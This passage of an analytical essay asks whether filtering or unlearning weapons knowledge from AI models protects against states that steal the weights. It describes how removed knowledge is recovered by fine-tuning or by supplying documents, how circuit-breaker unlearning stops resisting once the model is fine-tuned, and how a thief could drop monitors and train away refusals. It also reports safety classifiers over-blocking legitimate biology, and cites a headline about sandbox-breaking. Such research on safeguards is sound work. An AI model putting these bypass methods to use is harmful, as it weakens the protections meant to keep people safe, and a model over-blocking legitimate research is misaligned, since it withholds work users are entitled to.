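In the protein study, however, Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered model and its unfiltered counterpart the same further training on laboratory measurements. The recovered model stayed close to the unfiltered one throughout, and finished within 0.001 of it on viral proteins and within 0.005 on the rest. The filtered model that had not gone through recovery finished 0.063 behind on viral proteins. The recovery fine-tuning had therefore restored more than a test score, because the recovered model also learned a related task about as well as if its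 training data had never been filtered.

To replace a world-leading weapons specialist, a frontier model would need much more than facts, including a lot of practical judgement that people rarely write down. If an unfiltered model had this judgement, it might have come from thousands of sources across biology, and a short run of fine-tuning on weapons papers might not restore it. That is the best argument that recovery would cost more in a commercial model than the experiments suggest. But the judgement might come from ordinary biology that the filter left in, in which case the thief would already have most of it. A developer could test this by giving its best biologists and engineers a large budget and several months to restore the missing ability in its own filtered model. The amount they spent would be an upper limit on the cost to a state, which might find a cheaper way.

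## Knowledge supplied by documents and search, or worked out by the model

A thief may be able to get around the removal of knowledge from a stolen model without changing its weights. Filtering and unlearning limit what a model remembers, but someone can still put the missing material in its prompt or let it search for it. The model might also infer the material from related science that the developer left in. Experiments on small models suggest that supplying the material can work, while the claim that a model could infer it is supported mostly by argument.

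### Filtered models with the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models could use weapons-related biology that appeared in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the set used to build their filter. They wanted each question to have a single answer that experts would know without help, and to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

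The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book test. The small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine its own knowledge with the text provided. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book test to a search tool that always finds the right passage and nothing misleading. An ordinary search engine also returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, so a filtered model would probably do worse with one.

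Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, changed the open-book result by making filtered models resist answering correctly even with the abstract in the prompt. The method reacts to the topic whether the material comes from the weights or from a document. It also lowered scores on the ordinary tests. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a page that accompanies the released models, reports that one filtered model fell from 34.0% to 25.5% on the stricter multiple-choice biology questions, which is about chance, and from 44.8% to 41.5% on MMLU.

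This protection doesn't survive theft. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models first and then gave them the abstracts, none of the models resisted.

Many developers would not want a safeguard to block material in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), a paper on context-aware unlearning, treats it as desirable for a model to use removed knowledge when the user supplies it in the prompt. It calls this ability contextual utility and proposes a test for it, because businesses routinely give models their own documents to work from. A hospital that wants a summary of a paper on a dangerous virus needs a model with this ability, but the same ability makes unlearning a weaker safeguard.

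### What a model adds to the documents

The open-book test shows that a filtered model can use a passage, but says little about weapons work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, people could use the tool themselves, so the model would probably give them limited uplift. Let S(D) be a team's chance of success with a set of documents D, and S(D, M) its chance with the same documents and a model M. Then

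uplift = S(D, M) − S(D)

The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who has the abstract, so S(D) is close to 1 and the uplift is close to zero, no matter how well the filtered model does.

A weapons programme faces harder problems. Its scientists may have every relevant paper and still not know which result to trust or why an experiment failed. S(D) is low on such problems, and a model that reasons well about the papers could help them a lot. Filtering prevents this only to the extent that a model can't acquire the necessary judgement by reading papers in its prompt and has to train on them instead. No published experiment on filtered models has tested whether that training is necessary.

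The amount of text also matters. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning average about 6,200 tokens each, so a million-token prompt could hold about 160 of them, less than 1% of the set. A person or a search program has to choose which ones to include. Fine-tuning exposes the model to all the papers, although the model may not reproduce their details as exactly as it could with the text in its prompt. A thief can both fine-tune the model and put papers in its prompt, as in the attack that no model resisted.

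### Why this helps a state more than a customer

A company can limit which tools its customers use with its model, but a state that has stolen the weights can connect the model to any database or laboratory software and leave it working for months.

A state also has documents that no customer has. Its weapons programme would be reluctant to type secret reports into a foreign company's product, because the company might read them, but it wouldn't have that worry with a stolen copy of the model.

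A state could also give its documents to an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) put open-weight models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If a state relies on its own documents, stealing a closed model would mostly gain it that lead in general ability, which filtering is designed to leave intact. The case for removal is therefore weakest for a state with a good archive and few good scientists, much like the state in Anthropic's 2025 definition.

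### Search in place of memory

Research unrelated to weapons gives some idea of how well search can replace memorised knowledge. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to search from the beginning of pretraining by inserting search queries and the retrieved passages into ordinary web documents. The models learned to write the queries and to use the results to continue the document, but the training did not reward them for reproducing the results.

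With search, a 400-million-parameter model from Ponkshe and colleagues answered more questions correctly, on average over eight sets of factual questions, than SmolLM3-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, did without search. They estimate that pretraining SmolLM3-3B took about 6,700 times as much computing power. Their models were also more likely than conventionally pretrained ones to follow a supplied passage that contradicted well-known facts. However, a single passage often answers a trivia question, and the researchers allowed at most two searches per question, while designing and testing something new takes far more.

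Filtering may achieve less if large developers adopt this kind of training, because it makes models good at filling gaps in their memory from documents, which a thief would need a stolen filtered model to do.

Search seems to add less as models grow. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look up passages from their own pretraining data while answering MMLU questions, then calculated how much more pretraining compute they would have needed to score the same without retrieval. Retrieval was equivalent to 2.88 times the pretraining compute for the largest model and more for smaller ones, probably because large models already know much of what they would look up. A large filtered model would not know the filtered subject, so retrieval might help it much more there. The study did not test this, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not filter out any subject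 either.

### Wei's argument about research agents

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, argued against filtering in a post on X, partly because of the growth of tools. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a search engine, to carry out a task over many steps. Wei expected filtering to become less effective as agents do more of their own research and rely less on what they learned in training. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to filter that kind of data too, but that this did not give enough assurance against misuse. He also argued that narrow filters had relatively small effects and broad ones would remove too much useful science.

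Critics objected that Wei made a prediction without publishing evidence for it. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers welcomed the post but asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, and whether its tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks for agents. He also asked whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Anthropic's published filtering result, by Chen and colleagues, does not settle the matter because it measures performance on benchmark questions, not on agent tasks.

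Wei's claim about agents lacks published support, as critics say, but the mechanism behind it is hardly in doubt. The open-book test shows that small filtered models can use what they find, and larger models are generally better at searching and reading. It is still unknown how much of the lost ability an agent would recover on a long and difficult task. A developer that wants to rely on filtering has to test this and show that the agent would recover little.

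Others took Wei's reasoning further, arguing that filtering is unnecessary because a developer already needs either a model that declines to look up dangerous knowledge or a monitor that catches it doing so. The argument is reasonable for a company's own product, but it does not apply to stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without a monitor and train it not to decline. Wei acknowledged that a model without the knowledge would be harmless to lose, and that other safeguards rarely offer this.

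### Working out what the filter removed

A more ambitious objection to filtering is that a model could figure out the removed knowledge without documents that contain it. People worked out every existing dangerous technology from the science of their day, and a filter leaves most of that science in place. A model that reasons as well as they did could therefore work it out again, and a better one could do it faster.

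The main weakness of this argument is that those people ran experiments as well as reasoning, and many facts in biology are experimental results. Nobody can deduce from textbooks which changes researchers observed in a particular virus. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, places human knowledge on a scale from prehistory at 0 to the discovery of relativity at 1,000, with Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. It argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements that prompted the theory. It argues that a superintelligent AI would face the same limit.

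A filtered model, however, is much better placed than Archimedes to work out what it is missing. It knows algebra, calculus and nearly all of modern biology, and lacks only one advanced, specialised area, like a present-day scientist who has never read the journals of one subfield. A state's laboratories can also test the model's proposals and report the results back to it. That takes time and money, so filtering might still slow a weapons programme even if it did not stop it.

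Some defenders of filtering also suspect that working without a concept is disproportionately harder for a model than filling in a few missing facts. During pretraining, a model builds internal features that represent things it meets often, and it reasons by combining them. If the filter has removed every trace of an idea, the model has no feature for it and must construct the idea in words, step by step, each time it needs it. The defenders may be right, but this would offer limited protection because weapons science shares most of its concepts with ordinary microbiology, and a developer that wants a useful model will keep those.

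Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether discovery is just finding patterns in data. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), an essay on scientific discovery, argues that some discoveries require new axioms. Its example is general relativity, which Einstein began developing when the data posed no decisive crisis for Newtonian physics. Even if that is correct, it offers little reassurance about weapons, because a team that wants to match known work needs only results that others have already reached by ordinary means, without new axioms.

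### The evidence on inference

In the best-known early experiment on inference from scattered data, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris, although no training example said so. The researchers studied this problem because removing a dangerous fact from training data may leave hints to it spread across many documents. Such inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complicated patterns, but the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's.

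The protein experiments on viral data suggest the same thing. Training a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins narrowed its performance gap on viral ones. But this required extra training, so it does not show that a model can close the gap by reasoning alone.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a cleaner test early in 2026. It would give an AI system all the knowledge that existed before 1911 and check whether the system could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The main problem with a topic filter is that it can miss relevant documents. A cut-off date avoids this because nobody had written those documents yet, although misdated texts can still slip through. The paper *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt called "Machina Mirabilis" and still treats the outcome as open. *Testing Frontier Large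 Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses made-up physical laws instead. It tests separately whether a model can find a regularity in raw observations and whether it can restate that regularity so that others can apply it.

*Introducing talkie*, a post about a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931, comes closer to the situation of a filtered model. The model's developers tested such "vintage" models on writing Python, a programming language created decades later. Each prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at a problem. For comparison, they gave the same test to models of the same design trained on the modern web.

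In one success, the prompt contained a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places, and the vintage model had to write the function that decoded it. Its answer was the same line of code with a plus sign changed to a minus. The model had apparently learned enough from the prompt to reverse an operation, which is a real but very short inference. The scoring was also generous, since one correct answer in 100 counted as a success. That standard suits programming, where a computer can check all 100 answers in seconds. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, so a model that is right once in 100 attempts would be much less useful to a state.

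No published study appears to have measured how much of the missing ability a filtered model of commercial size recovers when it has search tools or a long time to reason. The experiments on small models show that documents can fill gaps in memory. The evidence on reasoning alone comes from toy problems and tests in other fields, which cannot show what a frontier model could work out about a subject that its developer had removed.

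## How much science must go for a state programme to gain nothing

A developer may worry that a model could look up or work out what a filter removed. It can then remove more than the papers on dangerous pathogens, including related science from which the model might reconstruct their contents. But each further removal also takes away something customers want, and the model could stop being useful to biologists before it stopped being useful to a weapons programme.

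### Entanglement

Entanglement is the overlap in facts and skills between weapons work and ordinary science. Vaccine developers study how a virus enters cells and how the immune system recognises it, as would someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Some nerve agents are close chemical relatives of pesticides. Designers of power reactors and nuclear bombs both calculate how neutrons spread through a material.

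Shared facts are easier to separate than shared skills. A fact usually comes from particular documents, so a careful filter can drop some facts and keep others, although ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most when Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive. Skills such as designing a controlled experiment, working out why it failed, or judging which of two papers to trust don't come from any single set of documents. A model picks them up from all of science, and probably from programming and mathematics too.

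Anthropic's tests for weapons ability include a lot of ordinary biology. According to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of research skills, to test for the novice threshold. They covered reading scientific figures, understanding laboratory protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. For the state threshold, it used questions about engineering harmless organisms, along with computing tasks that need standard tools for analysing genes and proteins. A model that did badly on all these tests would be of little use to a drug company.

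Classifiers have the same trouble with the boundary. Claude Fable, the publicly available version of Anthropic's top model, has classifiers that block risky biology requests. In August 2026 Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms, but it still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The November release cut biology blocks by about another 40%. Fable still blocked most biology research tasks and passed them to a weaker model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

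A filter is harder to get right than a classifier, because a developer must choose it before knowing what users will ask and can loosen it only with more pretraining. A classifier judges one request at a time, and the company can loosen it within weeks. If Anthropic put the boundary so far off with a classifier, it would be surprising if a first attempt at a filter did much better.

### Claude Opus 4

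Anthropic seems to have tried filtering on at least one commercial model, Claude Opus 4. According to a commenter in a forum discussion of Jerry Wei's post on filtering, the company removed some CBRN material from the training data to bring the model below the novice threshold, but the model did not end up conclusively below it. The commenter also said that Anthropic had looked into doing the same for later models and concluded that it would have to remove too much biology and chemistry.

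Anthropic's documents confirm the outcome but don't confirm that a filter was used. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it could confidently rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the state threshold but could not rule out the novice one. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, though according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) consists of classifiers, monitoring, vetting of exempt users, rewards for reported jailbreaks, outside threat intelligence and a procedure for quick repairs. The absence of data filtering from this plan doesn't count against the commenter's account, because the plan covers a model that might already have crossed the novice threshold, and a filter would have been an attempt to keep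 it from getting there.

The test results give some idea of where a filter could have fallen short.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's dividing lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' plans, compared with plans made using the internet alone | 1.70 times as good | 2.53 times as good | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant extra risk from 5 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules the threshold out, above 0.8 counts as evidence of crossing it |
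| Long virology task 2 | 0.635 | 0.72 | Same as task 1 |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and staff from the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The control group averaged 25% and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%, although every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic thought the ratio between these averages, 2.53, was too close to 2.8 to be reassuring.

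Opus 4 did no better than its predecessors on the weapons knowledge questions, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 18 of 33. But it did much better than Sonnet 4 on long tasks that combine knowledge with planning and software use. This is roughly what one would expect if a narrow filter had held back facts while general skill kept improving. The evidence is weak, because Anthropic considered the knowledge scores unreliable and published no comparison with an unfiltered Opus 4.

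The pattern also fits Anthropic's view that AI would add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes that need repeated interaction. The company wrote that its ASL-3 safeguards were not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. A filter that removes facts would do little to stop a model from giving advice over several weeks.

A filter that fails to keep a model below the novice threshold could still keep it below the state threshold, which takes a much more capable model to cross. Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be far below the state threshold, so the attempt couldn't have tested this. But the two thresholds also measure different things, and a model can approach the state threshold without learning any more about weapons.

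### Wei's reasons and O'Brien's reply

Besides the growth of tools, Wei rejected filtering because of the harm to science. Narrow filters did too little, and broader ones gave mixed results. He thought more research might improve them, but probably only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry from pretraining. He was not sure the reduction in risk was worth the loss to the life sciences. Anthropic preferred its classifiers, which it can adapt to different threats and update quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak.

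This comparison makes sense for misuse by customers, which was Wei's subject. Against theft by a state, the alternative to filtering is SL4 security or better, which is far more expensive than a classifier. A developer could agree with Wei about misuse and still find that a broad filter costs less than protecting the weights against a state.

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, was among those who questioned the post. He asked how much harmless knowledge of neighbouring biology Anthropic's filtered model had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, compared with an unfiltered model. He also asked whether the company had tried to repair the loss with further training on safe data. In his own project, replacing the removed documents with general biology had restored most of the lost harmless knowledge, and he suspected that such details of the method matter a lot.

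Wei answered none of this in the post, although small experiments are inexpensive. One participant in the discussion estimated that pretraining a six-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering changes with model size but lacked the computing power. He added that he would be delighted if Anthropic published such a study. Until someone publishes one, Wei's account is the best available report from inside a frontier company, but outsiders cannot check it.

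O'Brien also suggested that a model whose biology stopped at around the first year of a PhD would be enough for more than 99% of users, and that the missing dual-use knowledge might matter to a fairly small group of scientists. That limit happens to match Anthropic's 2025 working definition of the state threshold, which started from a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists. A model limited in this way would know no more biology than the state's own staff, but it could still help them by reading faster, reasoning better and working all night.

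### Attempts with hacking ability and open-weight models

Hacking ability provides a second piece of evidence about entanglement in commercial models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them without lowering its other abilities. It wanted to try out new safeguards on a model less dangerous than Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest at the time. The attempt may have had some effect, since the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised the system card as showing a model ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cyber ability. However, no version trained without the experiment is available for comparison, so cyber ability might have stayed level anyway.

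The Opus models' cyber ability didn't stay level for long. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, tested without safeguards, did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests. Claude Opus 5, released in July, did better again, though it was still well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting the weaknesses it found. Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained Opus 5 for cyber tasks and that any such skill probably came from general gains in ability. By September, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported.

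These results show that a dangerous ability can grow quickly as a model's general skill grows, even without deliberate training. They don't show that suppression fails, since Anthropic may not have repeated the experiment after Opus 4.7. Cyber is probably the worst case for removal, because attacking software takes nearly the same skills as writing and repairing it, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Weapons biology overlaps less with most customers' work, though it overlaps a lot with biologists' work.

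Developers of open-weight models have more reason to filter, because they can't put classifiers around a model that people run on their own machines. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, said in 2026 that it had filtered training data to limit a new model's hacking ability. O'Brien thought the results on the company's private tests looked fairly weak, and he worried that headlines would make filtering seem more robust than it was. He also found it hard to reconcile the negative results OpenAI had earlier reported with the positive ones from his own team and Anthropic. None of these companies has published a controlled comparison at full scale.

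### What a novice lacks and what a state lacks

A novice and a state team are short of different things, and a filter removes mainly what the novice lacks.

| What the model could supply | Novice | State team with trained scientists | Effect of a weapons filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published facts about dangerous agents | Struggles to find and sort them | Probably has them | Large |
| Guidance through known procedures | Needs it for weeks or months | Has staff who can do much of it | Moderate, since much of it is ordinary laboratory work |
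| Quick analysis, literature review and design work | Can make little use of it | Can use it at once | Small |
| Judgement about which new idea will work | Lacks it | Has some, but perhaps not at the highest level | Small, as far as it comes from general science |

In terms of a team's chance of success S, which depends on its documents D and its model, a filter that turns a model M into M_f reduces that chance by

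S(D, M) − S(D, M_f)

The difference is close to zero if D contains everything the filter removed and the model can use a document about as well as its own memory. Either condition may fail, because a state with a poor archive lacks some of the removed material and a model may reason less well about a subject it has only just read about. But both conditions are much closer to holding for a state than for a novice.

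O'Brien has changed his mind about how much AI can help experts. In late 2026 he wrote that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic about filtering, and that it had played down attacks that rely on search because he had been too influenced by the chatbots of mid-2025. He said that he could already write code well, yet a group of Claude agents running his experiments around the clock still helped him enormously. An agent can run a whole software experiment, but a biology team still has to do its laboratory work by hand, so the gain there would be smaller. It would still be the same kind of gain, and it wouldn't depend on the model knowing secrets that the expert doesn't.

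Trained scientists seek this kind of help. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This wording leaves open what the scientists intended, but they evidently found the model useful enough to keep asking it despite their training.

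The wording of the state thresholds supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's 2025 version refers to speed and novelty, which depend mainly on general scientific skill. The present version refers to specialist expertise, which depends partly on knowledge that a filter could remove and partly on experience that specialists never wrote down, so no model could have learned it from text.

### How near current models are

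Anthropic does not think any of its released models has crossed CB-2, but it no longer describes them as "significantly far away" from the state threshold, as it did in 2025 when writing about Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

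The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, describes a trial in which experts had 16 hours to write a research report with the model's help (quoted in thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Thirteen of the 16 participants in a scenario on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in a scenario on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5.

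Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate Mythos 5.2 made this work about seven times faster. Speed counted towards Anthropic's 2025 threshold but isn't in the current wording. The comparison is rough because writing a report is the part of research where a language model helps most, and a weapons programme spends much of its time in the laboratory.

The reports were not very good plans, and none has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but had subtle and pervasive failures of judgement. It cited papers with only a superficial connection to the problem, overestimated how new its ideas were, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered. thezvi agreed that the model should not count as crossing CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to specify what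 result would have counted, and doubted that this method would detect when a model does cross it.

The weaknesses that keep Anthropic's best model below CB-2 are in judgement, not factual knowledge. They appeared in scenarios about phages and rare earths, where a filter for dangerous pathogens might hardly affect the model's performance. If later models get better at judgement, as they have at most other things, they will probably close the gap whether or not the developer filters the training data. A filter might still make a difference at the threshold, because good judgement is less useful on an unfamiliar subject, but no public test measures how much less.

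### Where removal might still work against a state

The case for removal is strongest for nuclear weapons. Much of the important design knowledge is secret, and a state that lacked it couldn't just download the missing papers. The knowledge is also narrow, and few people outside weapons laboratories need it, so removing it from a model would barely affect customers. Wei allowed for such cases when he wrote that filtering could look quite different in areas with little dual-use information.

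A filter can remove secret nuclear knowledge only if that knowledge has leaked into the training data, and a developer would find it hard to recognise. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk since February 2024. To protect classified information, it gives the company only high-level scores and guidance. A developer in that position has no labelled examples for training a classifier, so the government would have to build the filter or at least check its results. Most of what a model knows about the subject is open physics and how to write simulations, which reactor engineering and astrophysics also use. For most states, the main obstacle has also been getting the uranium or plutonium, not designing the weapon. Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its threshold in 2026,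 so removing this knowledge would not change which of its security recommendations apply.

For biology, the best argument for removal relies on the phrase "end to end" in Anthropic's threshold. A team has to succeed at every stage, so a developer might not have to make the model bad at all of biology. It could concentrate on the stage with the least civilian use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a team with the model has a 90% chance at each of four stages. Its overall chance is

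0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

If removal cuts the chance of success at one stage to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 7%, even though the model is just as good at the other three. The team would still have to recruit a specialist for that stage, so the model would arguably remain below CB-2 under Anthropic's current wording.

This would remove much less science than the approach Wei rejected, but nobody seems to have tested it. It works only against a team that can't supply the missing stage itself. A state with an old weapons programme may know that stage well but lack expertise in another, in which case the stolen model gives it the help it needs. The developer doesn't know which state will steal the model, and different states lack different expertise. Protecting against more of them means removing knowledge of more stages, some of which is also used to make ordinary medicines.

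## Separate models and removable modules for approved users

Biologists, chemists and security researchers would lose the most from a broad filter, but a developer could vet them and give them access to a restricted model. The general model would then no longer have to meet virologists' needs, so the developer could filter it more heavily than Wei thought worthwhile and run it under existing security. How much this helps depends on how the developer builds the two versions and how small the restricted system stays.

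### Three ways to build the pair

The most thorough method is to pretrain two models, one on filtered data and one on all the data. The general model is never trained on the weapons material, and the restricted model learns it as well as any ordinary model would. But the second run costs as much as the first, about $300 million for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. A company that also wanted a model for virologists that lacks hacking skills, and one for security researchers that lacks virology knowledge, would need to pay for two more full runs.

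In his reply to Wei, Kyle O'Brien proposed branching, in which the developer pretrains one base model on filtered data and then copies it. One copy gets the usual fine-tuning and becomes the general model. The other first continues pretraining on the documents that the filter removed, plus any other sensitive material, and then gets the same fine-tuning. Only users who register in advance, such as biologists, can use this second model.

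Branching works because a filtered model can learn the missing subject with little training, which also helps anyone who steals the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested branching on models with 800 million parameters. Going by their settings, a full branch for one subject trained on about 200 million tokens, a little over 1% of the main run. They saw little sign that learning a subject late damaged what the model already knew, though earlier research suggested it could.

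The third method, gradient routing, trains both versions in a single run and separates them afterwards by deleting part of the model.

### How gradient routing separates knowledge

After each prediction, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. Normally it then adjusts every parameter. Gradient routing cancels some of these adjustments depending on the text, so that text about viruses, for example, mainly changes parameters set aside for viruses. Deleting those parameters should then remove most of what the model learned from that text.

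Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), partly at Anthropic. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which pass information between words, and a block called an MLP, which processes the signals for each word separately. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer for biology. They then trained the model on Wikipedia, following these rules:

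| Text | Parameters that run | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The developer switches off the reserved parameters while the model trains on some of the ordinary text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

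The rule for unlabelled text lets SGTM handle documents that a classifier misses. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the remaining parameters. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

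Shilov and colleagues found that training on unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters, even though nothing restricted the changes to them. Once those parameters specialise in a subject, further text on the subject tends to improve them rather than the rest of the model, an effect researchers call absorption.

In a test on Wikipedia, SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either of two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The SGTM model's loss of general knowledge was about the same as training an ordinary model with 5% less computing power. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the loss was equivalent to 38% less computing power for SGTM, 7% for the narrower filter and 67% for the broader one.

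Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology text, the same as for the stricter filter. Restoring it to a model unlearned with RMU took 13 million. The 92 million tokens equal about two-thirds of the biology text in the training corpus. For a model this small, however, the computing would cost only about a dollar at the prices used in the protein study.

These results describe the model after deletion, but approved users would get the version from before it. In the main configuration, that version was poor at biology, scoring only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more units for biology and let biology text change some of the shared parameters as well. This raised the biology score before deletion to that of an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computing power, but it also left more biology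 knowledge in the model after deletion, which went from matching an ordinary model trained with about 1% of the computing power to matching one trained with 12%.

### GRAM and its added modules

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, built a related method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Where SGTM reserves part of each existing layer, GRAM adds small extra MLPs, called modules, beside the main one, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

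h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

where h_in is the signal entering the block, E_core is the main MLP, and E₁, E₂ and so on are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training proceeds in batches, which are groups of passages, and the rules depend on what a batch contains.

1. For a batch on a sensitive subject such as virology, the core and the virology module both run. The training program always updates the virology module, and in the main experiments it updated the shared parameters only half the time.
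2. For a batch of ordinary text, the core runs and learns. One time in five, the program also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
3. For a batch with no label, everything runs and everything learns.
4. After training, the developer deletes or switches off the modules that a given user should not have.

Under the first rule, half of the virology batches update the part of the model that everyone receives. Roland and colleagues allow this because the sensitive text also improves the model's general knowledge. They can adjust the proportion of batches used this way.

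### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare methods with a measure close to Rathi and Radford's slowdown. They take an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data, and find the step in its training at which it had the same loss on a subject as the model under test. The compute ratio is

CR = L⁻¹(ℓ_model) / L⁻¹(ℓ_ordinary)

where L⁻¹(ℓ) is the step at which the ordinary model reached loss ℓ, and ℓ_ordinary is its loss at the end. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts the subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.6 means that it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through. An ideal restricted-access system would score 1 on everything a user may have and 0 on the rest. The ratio for the removed subjects is the forget score.

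Their first test used 26-million-parameter models and children's stories. Four story topics, such as alien encounters, stood in for sensitive subjects. The test included two kinds of branching. One copies and retrains the whole model, and the other freezes the base model and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each topic.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics the user may have | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief fine-tuning |
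|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching, whole model | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering almost exactly. Even filtering left a forget score of 0.78, because a model can predict much of a story about aliens from other stories. Every method except filtering had the same total computing budget, which left branching with a weaker base model and partly explains its lower forget scores.

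Roland and colleagues also varied how often sensitive text could update the shared parameters. When it never did, the score on permitted topics was 0.88 and the forget score was 0.69. When it always did, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and brief fine-tuning then raised the forget score to 0.97. Shilov and colleagues found much the same trade-off with SGTM.

### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

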